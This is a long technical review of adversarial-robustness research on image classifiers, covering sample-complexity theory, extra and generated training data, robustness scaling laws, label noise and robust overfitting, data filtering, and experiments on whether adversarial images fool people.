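Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 exists, but their construction needs every image of every class, and the training set holds only 50,000 images. According to the view that data is the main limit, robust accuracy is low because networks are trained on too few examples and developers lack the computation to train on many more.

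Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a large network on CIFAR-10. The trained network withstood attacks on almost every training image but on only 47% of test images, although it classified about 87% of test images correctly when they were not attacked. The network was evidently large enough to be robust on images it had seen, but this robustness did not carry over to new images, as one would expect if the training set were too small.

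### Why robust accuracy can take more examples

Schmidt and colleagues constructed a task in which this can be proved. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and consists of d numbers:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

Here θ is a fixed pattern that the learner does not know, z is random noise with variance 1 in each number, and σ sets the strength of the noise. In the simplest case, every entry of θ is +1 or −1. The noise is much larger, with σ proportional to d^(1/4), so a single number provides almost no information about the label, but all d numbers together determine it.

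A learner can estimate θ by multiplying each training example by its label and averaging the results. With n examples, the estimate is

$$w = \theta + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,z$$

The learner then labels a new input x by the sign of w · x. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move w · x towards the wrong sign by up to ε Σ|w_i|, as with the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues.

Suppose d is 1,000,000 (about the number of values in a colour photograph of 577 by 577 pixels), σ is 15.8 and ε is 0.25. The score of an unaltered input then averages 1,000,000 in favour of the right class.

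| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Score the attack removes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.99% | 3,160,000 | 0% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 1,017,000 | about 42% |
| 20 | above 99.99% | 733,000 | above 99.99% |

After one example, each entry of w is off by about 16 times the size of the entry of θ it estimates. On an ordinary input, these errors vary randomly in direction and mostly cancel over a million numbers. An attacker who knows w can line up every change to the input with the errors, so their effects add up. More examples help because they shrink the errors. If d grows by a factor of 100, σ² grows by a factor of ten, and the learner needs ten times as many examples to be equally robust.

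Schmidt and colleagues proved that this growth with √d is nearly unavoidable. Where one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, the number needed for robust accuracy satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for constants c and c′. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm. To prove it, they treat θ as random and ask what a learner can know after n examples. As far as the learner can tell, new inputs of class +1 form a cloud centred on its best estimate m, and inputs of class −1 form an identical cloud centred on −m. With few examples, every entry of m is smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract m from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Both clouds now have the same centre, and any classifier gets half of the attacked inputs wrong on average. The same two changes work against every algorithm, so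 attacks in this model also transfer.

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, no amount of data would help, because the attack makes the two classes coincide. Here a robust classifier exists (the sign of θ · x), and a learner can find it with enough examples.

The theorem is harder to apply to photographs than its paper's title suggests. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) restates it for tasks where ordinary accuracy takes n₀ examples instead of one. Robustness then takes about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, where ε is below one half. For CIFAR-10, the main benchmark, d = 3,072, so this factor exceeds 1 only if fewer than about 200 images are enough for ordinary accuracy, ignoring constants. Ordinary accuracy takes more images than that, so the formula, taken literally, predicts no gap. Schmidt and colleagues also mention that real images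 might escape the bound, either because they contain less noise or because a network's design already supplies some information about θ.

Their second model shows how much the classifier's design can matter. Every number in it is +1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy. But a classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough. Adding a similar layer to networks greatly reduced the number of images they needed on MNIST, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many values.

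Schmidt and colleagues tested for this gap in real images by training networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. In all three, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took far more images than reaching the same level of clean accuracy. SVHN has more than 600,000 images, enough to show clean accuracy levelling off well before robust accuracy did.

### Unlabelled photographs

Labelling images by hand is expensive, but Carmon and colleagues argue that robustness mostly doesn't need more labels. It requires a network's answer to stay the same around ordinary images, whatever that answer is. They used a procedure called self-training:

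1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Adversarially train a new network on both sets.

In the two-class model above, they proved that this works with only as many true labels as ordinary accuracy requires. Wrong labels do little harm in this model. If 75% of the labels are right, the average is close to θ/2, which points in the same direction as θ. Irrelevant inputs do more damage. If only half the unlabelled examples belong to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many in total.

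Carmon and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10's training set with 500,000 pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection CIFAR-10 came from. Their network reached 62.5% robust accuracy and 89.7% clean accuracy. TRADES, the form of adversarial training they built on, reached 55.4% and 84.9%, and the strongest earlier method in their comparison reached 57.4% and 87.1%. They used gradient attacks that predate AutoAttack, so the robust figures are probably a little high. An ordinary network trained on the same enlarged set reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so extra data improves adversarial training but doesn't replace it.

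SVHN's 531,000 extra images are already labeled, so they could be used to test directly how much the labels help. With the labels removed, the extra images still added 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy. Restoring the labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently tested the same idea, also taking its extra images for CIFAR-10 from Tiny Images.

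Suitable photographs soon ran short. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images added 1.83 points. It also reports that the more images are taken from the collection, the less likely they are to show any of the ten classes. The collection's owners later withdrew it because it contained offensive images.

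### Generated images

By 2020 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.87% with the extra photographs and 57.14% without them. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tried to close this gap with artificial images. They used a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. This kind of network turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Its images, combined with a technique that pastes part of one picture into another, brought robust accuracy to 64.20%. Later that year, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reached 66.10%, slightly above the 65.87% achieved with the extra photographs.

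Even very poor generated images can improve robustness. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew a million samples from it. The samples are blurred smears of colour, but training on a mix of 20% samples and 80% photographs raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Mixes with less than half real photographs lowered it. They argue that an ordinary network already labels realistic images well, but adversarial training has too few images on which to enforce those labels. Generated images can fill this gap if they cover the range of realistic images and are seldom adversarial examples for the network that labels them.

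Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training method but switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM. Robust accuracy rose to 70.69%, with 93.25% clean accuracy. They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the network (a 28-layer WideResNet) and the length of training fixed.

| Generated images | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
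|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 64.28% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first row shows robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on test images late in training. Rebuffi and colleagues saw it disappear when they added 500,000 Tiny Images, and here it disappears with 500,000 generated images. This is the clearest evidence that robust models need more data, since the extra images alone add about ten points of robust accuracy.

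The gains almost stop after a million images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the network, but the length of training also contributes. Each network processed about 20 million images, at most 16 million of them generated, so most of the largest set went unused. When they trained six times as long with 20 million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, doubling the training time lowered robust accuracy. More data and more computation therefore help mainly when combined.

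These gains support a different claim from the one Schmidt and colleagues proved. Their theorem covers every learning algorithm, including one that generates images from the training data and then trains on them. The generators that produced these gains had seen only the 50,000 training photographs. If those photographs had held too little information for a robust accuracy above 57%, a generator trained only on them could not have raised it to 70%. Much of the earlier shortfall must therefore have come from how adversarial training used the data.

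Information from outside the training set may still matter. Wang and colleagues also ran tests on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where a network trained without generated images had a robust accuracy of 21.56%. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while adding a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%.

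### How image quality affects robustness

Researchers measure the quality of generated images with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of an image classifier's internal activations on generated and real images. Lower values mean a closer match. Wang and colleagues lowered the quality of EDM's images by using fewer steps from noise to picture. With a million images and everything else fixed, robust accuracy was 57.78% at an FID of 35.54, 62.81% at 2.48 and 63.35% at 1.82. Most of the gain comes from removing gross defects. Differences among the best sets are a few tenths of a point, not far above the variation of about 0.12 points between repeated runs.

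### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of network size, data quantity and data quality together. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from the generator EDM at five settings and from two other generators, PFGM++ and DG. Each network saw each image about once, so more training always meant more data. The experiments covered 233 combinations of network and dataset.

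They then fitted a formula for the test loss L, which combines performance on clean and attacked images. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of images, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where A = 6.69, B = 9.89 and E = 0.48. The first term is the loss due to a network that is too small, and the second is the loss due to too few images. The third remains however large the network and the dataset become. Worse images raise the third term and lower the second, so adding more of them stops paying off sooner. By this formula, perfect images would beat images with an FID of 1.65 by about one point of accuracy in a set of 5 million, and by about six points in an unlimited set.

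The researchers did not use every source to fit the formula:

| Source | FID | Use |
|---|---|---|
| EDM, 5 steps | 35.54 | Left out, because the formula fits it poorly |
| EDM, 6 steps | 14.26 | Held out as a test |
| EDM, 7 steps | 6.79 | Fitted the FID exponents |
| EDM, 10 steps | 2.48 | Fitted the FID exponents |
| EDM, 20 steps | 1.82 | Fitted the FID exponents |
| PFGM++ | 1.76 | Held out as a test |
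| DG | 1.65 | Fitted the other constants |

The formula predicted the losses on both held-out sources well. PFGM++ was an easy test because its quality lies between those of two sources used in fitting. The six-step EDM images were a harder test because their FID was about twice as high as any used in fitting. The formula fails at an FID of 35.54, so Bartoldson and colleagues built a more complicated version to cover that case.

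The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more data. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model trained in the ordinary way. For a total of C operations, the loss is lowest when

$$N \propto C^{0.48} \quad\text{and}\quad D \propto C^{0.52}$$

With 100 times the computation, the best network has about 9 times as many parameters (100^0.48) and trains on about 11 times as many images (100^0.52). Those increases shrink the first two terms of the loss by about 42% and leave the third unchanged. For the worst images, a simpler fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, so the same increase in computation would go into a network 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much data.

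By this standard, the record network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training set. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, about a point higher. Their largest network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, which took more than 10²¹ operations. It reached 73.71%. The best figure that Bunzel found on the leaderboard in 2026 was only about a point higher.

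### The predicted plateau

To turn losses into accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

With unlimited perfect images and a network of unlimited size, L falls to 0.48 and robust accuracy levels off at 89.8%, close to their estimate for people. With the best-quality images they had, the ceiling is about 84%. They estimate that, even with unlimited perfect data, reaching human level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. They conclude that progress will have to come from better algorithms and architectures.

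The formula implies that using 100 times the computation of the 73.71% network would add only about four points. This prediction deserves some confidence because it extrapolates only modestly from networks the researchers trained.

The plateau and the figure of 10³⁰ operations deserve much less confidence. The runs behind the formula used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10²⁰ operations, so the figure lies almost ten orders of magnitude beyond data that span only three. The computation required also rises steeply near the ceiling. By the formula, going from 87% to 88% takes about 45 times as much, so a small error in the ceiling changes the estimate enormously. With the constants as published, the ceiling is 89.8%, slightly below the human estimate of 90.46%, so no amount of computation would reach human performance. At 10³⁰ operations the formula gives 88.7%. The figure of 10³⁰ is better read as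 a sign that the curve is nearly flat than as an estimate of the computation needed to match humans.

The ceiling depends on the choice of formula too. The more complicated version has a lowest possible loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the ceiling near 87%. The simplest method fits a plain power law, which has no constant term and so no ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues list the loss each method predicts for 10²⁵ operations with PFGM++ images. Using the straight line to convert these losses gives robust accuracies of about 88% for the simple power law, 80% for the main formula and 79% for the complicated one. The existing training runs are too small to distinguish these curves, but runs at that scale could.

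The straight-line relationship between loss and accuracy is another weakness. It fits the observed networks closely, but it must bend somewhere, because it would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss. The researchers read off the plateau at a loss of 0.48, well below the loss of about 0.73 that the formula gives for the best network in the original grid.

An FID of zero also does not guarantee the perfect data that the prediction assumes. Wang and colleagues compute FID against the training photographs, so a generator that reproduced those 50,000 photographs would score close to zero without adding any new images. The scaling runs cannot show how a network would respond to an unlimited supply of new, correctly labelled photographs, because nobody has such a supply for CIFAR-10.

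### Beyond CIFAR-10

All of these runs used one dataset, one family of architectures and the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues themselves call for tests with other datasets and models, such as vision transformers on ImageNet. (A transformer splits a picture into patches and learns how they relate.)

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares released models of many kinds and sizes on larger photographs. The average success rate of its attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, from nearly 50% for some small models to below 15% for DINOv2-G, one of the largest. This agrees with the slow, steady gains on CIFAR-10, but none of the attacks searched for a model's weakest point. They were random noise, geometric masks, pasted objects, and standard sets of corrupted or redrawn images. The larger models also differ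 from the smaller ones in ways other than size.

In language, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of robustness. It uses text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same amount of text. The attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose which tokens (words or pieces of words) to insert. In a case study on spam detection, the computation needed to bring the attack's success rate below 10% grew roughly as N^0.6, where N is model size. A model ten times larger would then need about four times as much computation for its defence, while its original training took ten times as much. Defence would therefore take less computation relative to training as models grow, which is more hopeful than the CIFAR-10 result. However, the attacker's effort stayed the same at every model size, and the result depends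 on the attack used in training. After training against a weaker attack that inserts random tokens, no classifier of any size reached the target.

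## The view that data quality matters more than quantity

The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues measure data quality by FID, which describes a whole set of images at once. Other researchers use the word for properties of single images and labels:

- whether the label is correct
- whether the label records how far people disagree about the image
- whether the image belongs in the collection at all
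- how hard the image is for a network to learn

Data quality has more than one aspect, so a blurred photograph of a cat can have the correct label and still be a poor training example.

### Why wrong labels do more harm under attack

Large networks can fit every label in a training set, including the wrong ones, and still classify new images accurately. Researchers call this benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) proved that it can leave a classifier with almost no robustness.

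Suppose that all inputs fall into N equally common clusters, each with radius ρ and a single true class, and that random errors flip a share η of the training labels. A classifier that fits the whole training set must give the wrong answer at each flipped example. Every other input in the same cluster lies within 2ρ of that example, so an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can move any of them onto it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every cluster contains a flipped example once the number of training examples m satisfies

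$$m \ge \frac{N}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

With 100 clusters and 1% wrong labels, 76,000 examples are enough for a 95% probability that every cluster contains at least one mislabeled example. About 760 of the examples are mislabeled. A classifier that errs at exactly those points has a clean accuracy of practically 100%, because a new input almost never coincides with one of them. Its robust accuracy is zero if every cluster contains such a point, because an adversary can then move any input to a mislabeled point in the same cluster.

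If the share of wrong labels stays the same, more data makes this problem worse, because wrong labels appear in more clusters. This is the clearest theoretical case for quality over quantity, but it applies only loosely to photographs. Yang and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test image is at least seven times the standard budget away from any training image with a different label, so an attacker can't move a test image onto a mislabelled training image. On CIFAR-10, a wrong label can matter only if the network extends the wrong answer far beyond the mislabelled image.

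Neural networks seem to become more vulnerable to adversarial attack when they fit wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues took one picture of a 0 and one of a 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. When the noise was weak, the examples of each digit were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it made few errors with or without an attack. When the noise was stronger, the network fitted every label, and its errors under attack jumped, even at rates of mislabelling that left its error without an attack close to zero. In the network's internal representation, most of the adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training examples. The network also learned the wrong labels last, so stopping the training early left it with fewer adversarial examples.

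Later work both strengthens and limits the result. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem, but its experiments suggest that natural labelling errors harm robustness less than randomly spread ones. That seems plausible, because people's mistakes probably cluster on unclear images. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that fitting noise can ruin robustness even when the true function is robust. By contrast, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still be nearly as robust as possible, provided the attacks are moderate. The results are compatible because the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues requires a mislabelled example within an attack's reach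 of nearly every input, and examples tend to lie far apart in high dimensions.

### What adversarial training does with wrong and rare examples

Adversarial training makes a network less likely to fit wrong labels, but in one experiment the network still fitted most of them. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, or about 9,000 training images. Since a random label is right one time in ten, roughly 8,100 of these labels were wrong. An ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of them from the randomised group, so it fitted almost all the correct labels but also about seven-eighths of the wrong ones.

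The researchers also found real labelling errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adversarially trained networks had fitted none of them. But they found these errors by inspecting the training images that such networks got wrong, so they would have missed any wrong labels that the networks had fitted.

Adversarial training also fails to fit unusual images with correct labels, such as a rare kind of cat. A network can't distinguish a rare cat from a mislabelled one when it has only a handful of examples. Failing to fit these images lowers clean accuracy, because the test set contains similar ones. One ResNet-50 fitted 99.98% of the CIFAR-10 training images after ordinary training and 86.03% after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. Its clean test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 81.62%. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical images, one from the training set and one from the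 test set, that an ordinary network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one got wrong.

Sanyal and colleagues stress that correcting every label would not make an ordinary network robust. They suggest that more detailed labels could also help. CIFAR-100, a dataset related to CIFAR-10, gives each image both a narrow class and a broad one. One network learned the narrow classes and added up their scores within each broad class. It made fewer errors under attack than a network that learned the broad classes directly, at every attack budget tested. Both networks had the same design and learned from the same images, so the gain came from the labels.

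### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is a fall in robust accuracy on test images late in adversarial training. It usually doesn't happen in ordinary training, where test accuracy keeps rising or levels off. Rice and colleagues, who described it in 2020, found that the standard remedies worked no better than stopping training early.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, trace the problem to the labels of the attacked images, which no longer fully match what the images show. Addepalli and colleagues later tried to repair the same mismatch at large budgets. If an attacked frog looks slightly like a deer, its correct label might be 90% frog and 10% deer. When the attack changes every image this much and the labels stay the same, training is affected much as if at least 10% of the labels were wrong, even if no image has clearly changed class.

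They derived a lower limit on this label noise. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

Here q is the average probability that the assigned label is right for an unaltered image. L is the fastest rate at which the true label probabilities change with the image, and σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of those probabilities. When the budget ε is small, the first term dominates, so the noise grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the original images. Nobody knows L or the curvatures for photographs, so the formula can't be used to calculate how much noise there will be.

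Dong and colleagues tested the idea without adversarial training. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, saved the results with their original labels, and trained a new network on them. When the attack budget was 16/255, the network's test error fell and then rose again. This did not happen with unaltered images or with random noise at a radius of 80/255. The overfitting therefore depends on the direction of the changes, not only their size.

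Their remedy is to replace the labels. They adversarially train one network, then use its predictions on attacked images as labels for a second. On CIFAR-10, each new label is 80% the first network's prediction, slightly softened, and 20% the original label. An automatic procedure chooses these settings. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 then hardly falls during training:

| Images | Original labels, best | Original labels, end of training | New labels, best | New labels, end of training |
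|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% | 41.42% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% | 19.75% | 26.36% | 26.24% |
| TinyImageNet | 17.20% | 15.40% | 18.29% | 18.39% |

The new labels provide most of their benefit at the end of training. They add between one and two points compared with a network that stopped training at the best moment.

The experiments show that softer labels prevent robust overfitting. They are weaker evidence that the old labels were wrong, because Dong and colleagues used a network's predictions, not human judgements, as a substitute for the true labels. *NoiLIn* (2021) complicates their account, because its method deliberately mislabels some training images during adversarial training and also reduces robust overfitting. If wrong labels cause the problem, adding more should make it worse. The harm may instead come from memorising a fixed, fully certain label for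 each image, which would explain both results. A network cannot memorise labels that change at random from one pass to the next, so they would have much the same effect as softer ones.

### Labels that record how people disagree

People can supply soft labels directly. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 online workers on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 for each image. If 40 of 50 people call a picture a cat and 10 call it a dog, its label becomes 80% cat and 20% dog.

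They took eight networks of different designs, all already trained on the usual training set. They trained each one further on 9,000 of the newly labelled images at a time, once with the human labels and once with the ordinary ones, and then attacked both versions. None of the networks had adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to four steps, half the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

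Average accuracy under Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack rose from 20.8% with ordinary labels to 24.5% with human labels. Five of the eight networks improved, one stayed the same and two got slightly worse. The largest gain was 12 points. Under PGD, accuracy fell to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human labels.

Peterson and colleagues also report that training on human labels roughly halved the loss after the one-step attack. After the attack, a typical network trained on ordinary labels gave the correct class a probability of about 0.4%, and one trained on human labels gave it about 6%. The networks trained on human labels are therefore less confident in their errors, but an attacker who only needs a wrong answer still succeeds almost every time. The claim in the paper's title holds for a weak attack but barely holds for a strong one.

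The attack tests also can't show whether human judgement was responsible for the gain. Peterson and colleagues compared the human labels with other soft labels, including averages for each class and blends of two images, in their tests on unaltered images. But they attacked only the networks trained on human labels or ordinary ones, so any soft label might have produced a similar gain. The human labels also describe the original photographs, whereas Dong and colleagues argue that the attacked versions need new labels.

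Collecting the labels for only some of the images would cost less. Most of the disagreement was in about 30% of the images, so the other 70% could keep their ordinary labels with little loss.

### Curated and uncurated web images

Far larger datasets allow a different comparison, between images that someone has selected with care and images gathered in bulk. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* covers 36 released models whose training sets range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measures the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after an alteration. With x for the number of training images, the fitted line is

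$$\text{success rate} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x$$

According to the study's summary, ten times as much data gives a benefit of 3.2%, which the formula shows to be percentage points. The line falls from about 36% to 23% over the full range of dataset sizes.

Larger models are usually trained on more data, so this effect overlaps with the drop of 13.4 points for ten times as many parameters. When the researchers fitted both together, ten times the data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times the parameters lowered it by 12.5. By that formula, going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion with model size unchanged would lower the success rate by about two points. This may understate the value of data, because among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more images were almost always more robust.

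The success rate is an average over six kinds of alteration:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent patterns of circles, diamonds, squares or knitting, modelled on the ones in hCaptcha's tests for telling people from bots
- a second, more adjustable family of geometric patterns
- objects from COCO, another image collection, added to the picture
- ImageNet-C, a standard set of corruptions such as blur
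- ImageNet-R, a set of artistic versions of ImageNet classes

Most of these are fixed in advance and the rest are random, so they measure how well a model handles unusual images, not its worst-case robustness. A model can do well on them and still fail completely under PGD, as Croce and colleagues' attacks on CLIP suggest.

The strongest evidence for curation in the study comes from DINOv2, a family of models that learn from 142 million selected images without labels. The largest version had the lowest average success rate of all, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models, which learn from images and captions, came close, but their training set was about 155 times as large. Many CLIP models did worse than the size of their training sets would predict, and the researchers presume poor web data is the reason.

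They did not test that explanation, and the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to support it. DINOv2 differs from CLIP in its training objective as well as its data. Some of the CLIP models also had carefully selected data. One had 986 million parameters and was trained on 5 billion images that a filtering network had selected, yet it did worse than a DINOv2 model with 306 million parameters, which selection alone can't explain. The paper's abstract lists the training objective among the decisive factors, but its conclusion describes the objective's effect as limited. Average success rates were 27.9% for contrastive models such as CLIP, 28.4% for self-supervised ones such as DINOv2 and 34.3% for supervised ones, but those groups also differ in size and data.

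### Removing the hardest training images

To isolate data quality, an experiment has to change which images a network learns from while the number of images, the network and the training method stay the same. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, did this for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They scored each training image by its learning stability, the share of passes through the data in which the network classified an attacked version of it correctly:

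$$s(x) = \frac{\text{passes with a correct answer under attack}}{\text{all passes}}$$

Each image's score is the share of passes in which the network gets it right, so an image it gets right in 90 of 100 passes scores 0.9. The ranking was similar across several network designs and training methods. The researchers call low-scoring images low-quality. Many look ambiguous, and some are hard for people to identify after a small attack. After inspecting these images, the researchers concluded that they are not simply mislabeled.

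They then removed more and more images, either at random or starting with the lowest scores, and adversarially trained a new network from scratch each time. Random removal quickly lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But with PGD training, they could remove the lowest-scoring 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of TinyImageNet and lose less than one point of robust accuracy. Removing only the very lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy above that of the full set. Both procedures remove the same number of images, so the difference must come from which images remain.

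The same images are largely responsible for robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, it disappeared when the researchers removed the hardest 30% or so of the images under PGD training, or about 50% under TRADES. Removing images at random did not eliminate it. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tracks the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest images through training. Robust accuracy on test images began to fall rapidly just as the network began to fit the hard images, while its accuracy on the easy ones did not change. The effect was stronger with larger budgets. The timing alone is weak evidence, because both changes began when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Together with the removal experiments, though, it is good evidence that fitting hard images causes the decline.

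"Low quality" is a misleading name for these images, though. The score depends on how an adversarially trained network handles an image, so it doesn't measure a defect that someone could find without training such a network. When Dong and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into halves by score, ordinary training on the harder, "low-quality" half gave higher clean accuracy than training on the easier half. This fits Sanyal and colleagues' finding that robust networks lose clean accuracy by ignoring rare examples. Whether an image is worth keeping depends on the budget and on how much clean accuracy a developer will give up.

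Careful selection does not produce robustness by itself. *CÆNL* (2026) tests a method of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the images that people should label next. Clean accuracy improved, but under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255, the final networks classified at most one of 5,000 images correctly. Under smaller perturbations, the method had no clear overall advantage over choosing images at random.

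Even with adversarial training, filtering mostly preserves robustness, while adding data can raise it a great deal, as the generated images of Wang and colleagues did. Those images may have ended robust overfitting in the same way that filtering does, by giving the network less opportunity to memorise hard photographs. Without them, the network trained on each of the 50,000 photographs about 400 times. When generated images made up four-fifths of the training, that fell to about 80 times.

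## Whether people are fooled by the images that fool models

Neither more nor better training data has made networks as accurate as people on attacked images. This comparison assumes that people resist the changes that fool networks. If people are fooled too, the gap is smaller than it appears, and networks are being held to a standard that people don't meet either. If people do resist these changes, a robust classifier of photographs is possible, and networks must fail because of what they learn or the data they learn from.

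The human oracle defines people's labels as correct, so by that standard people can't be fooled. Experimenters therefore usually take the label of the unaltered picture as correct and test whether people label the altered picture differently. If people do this only when hurried, the attack has fooled them. If they still do it after a long look, the picture has probably changed class, and a network that keeps the old label is making an invariance error.

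Researchers have described three different effects as fooling people:

- **Bias between two labels.** People must choose between two answers, and the attack pushes their choices away from 50%. They may find both answers absurd.
- **Fewer correct answers.** People name the original class less often. Blurring the picture could do the same.
- **Change to any chosen class.** The attacker picks a class in advance and people report seeing it.

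Attacks on ordinary networks routinely achieve the last of these with changes too small to see.

### Brief viewing

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks transfer from networks to people. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because an attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a first layer to each network that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. They used ImageNet photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The perturbation budget was 32/255, which is eight times the usual one for ImageNet and large enough to notice.

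Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise, and pressed one of two buttons to name the class. At that speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so their accuracy can show a small effect. The brain also has less time to use its feedback connections, which the networks in the study lacked.

As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, so it kept its size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture. Two networks that were not used to design the attacks changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of these control images, while attacks with the perturbation the right way up succeeded against these networks 57% to 89% of the time.

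People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the controls. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that the error rate in the same data rose by four to nine percentage points (95% confidence interval). Accuracy was lower on the attacked pictures in 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for each pair of classes they worked on.

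In another condition, both of the available answers were wrong. For example, people saw an airplane that the attack had pushed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". The perturbation budget was slightly larger, at 40/255. People chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. The bias was clear when they answered quickly but undetectable when they answered slowly. Simply degrading the picture would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so the perturbations must have carried some information about the attacker's class.

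Elsayed and colleagues say they fooled people without changing the true class, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original animal or vegetable. Veerabadran and colleagues later checked this with pictures of cats and dogs. Fifty people with no time limit misnamed 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. Some of the perturbations may therefore have covered details that people need to tell a cat from a dog, and this may also explain part of the effect under brief viewing.

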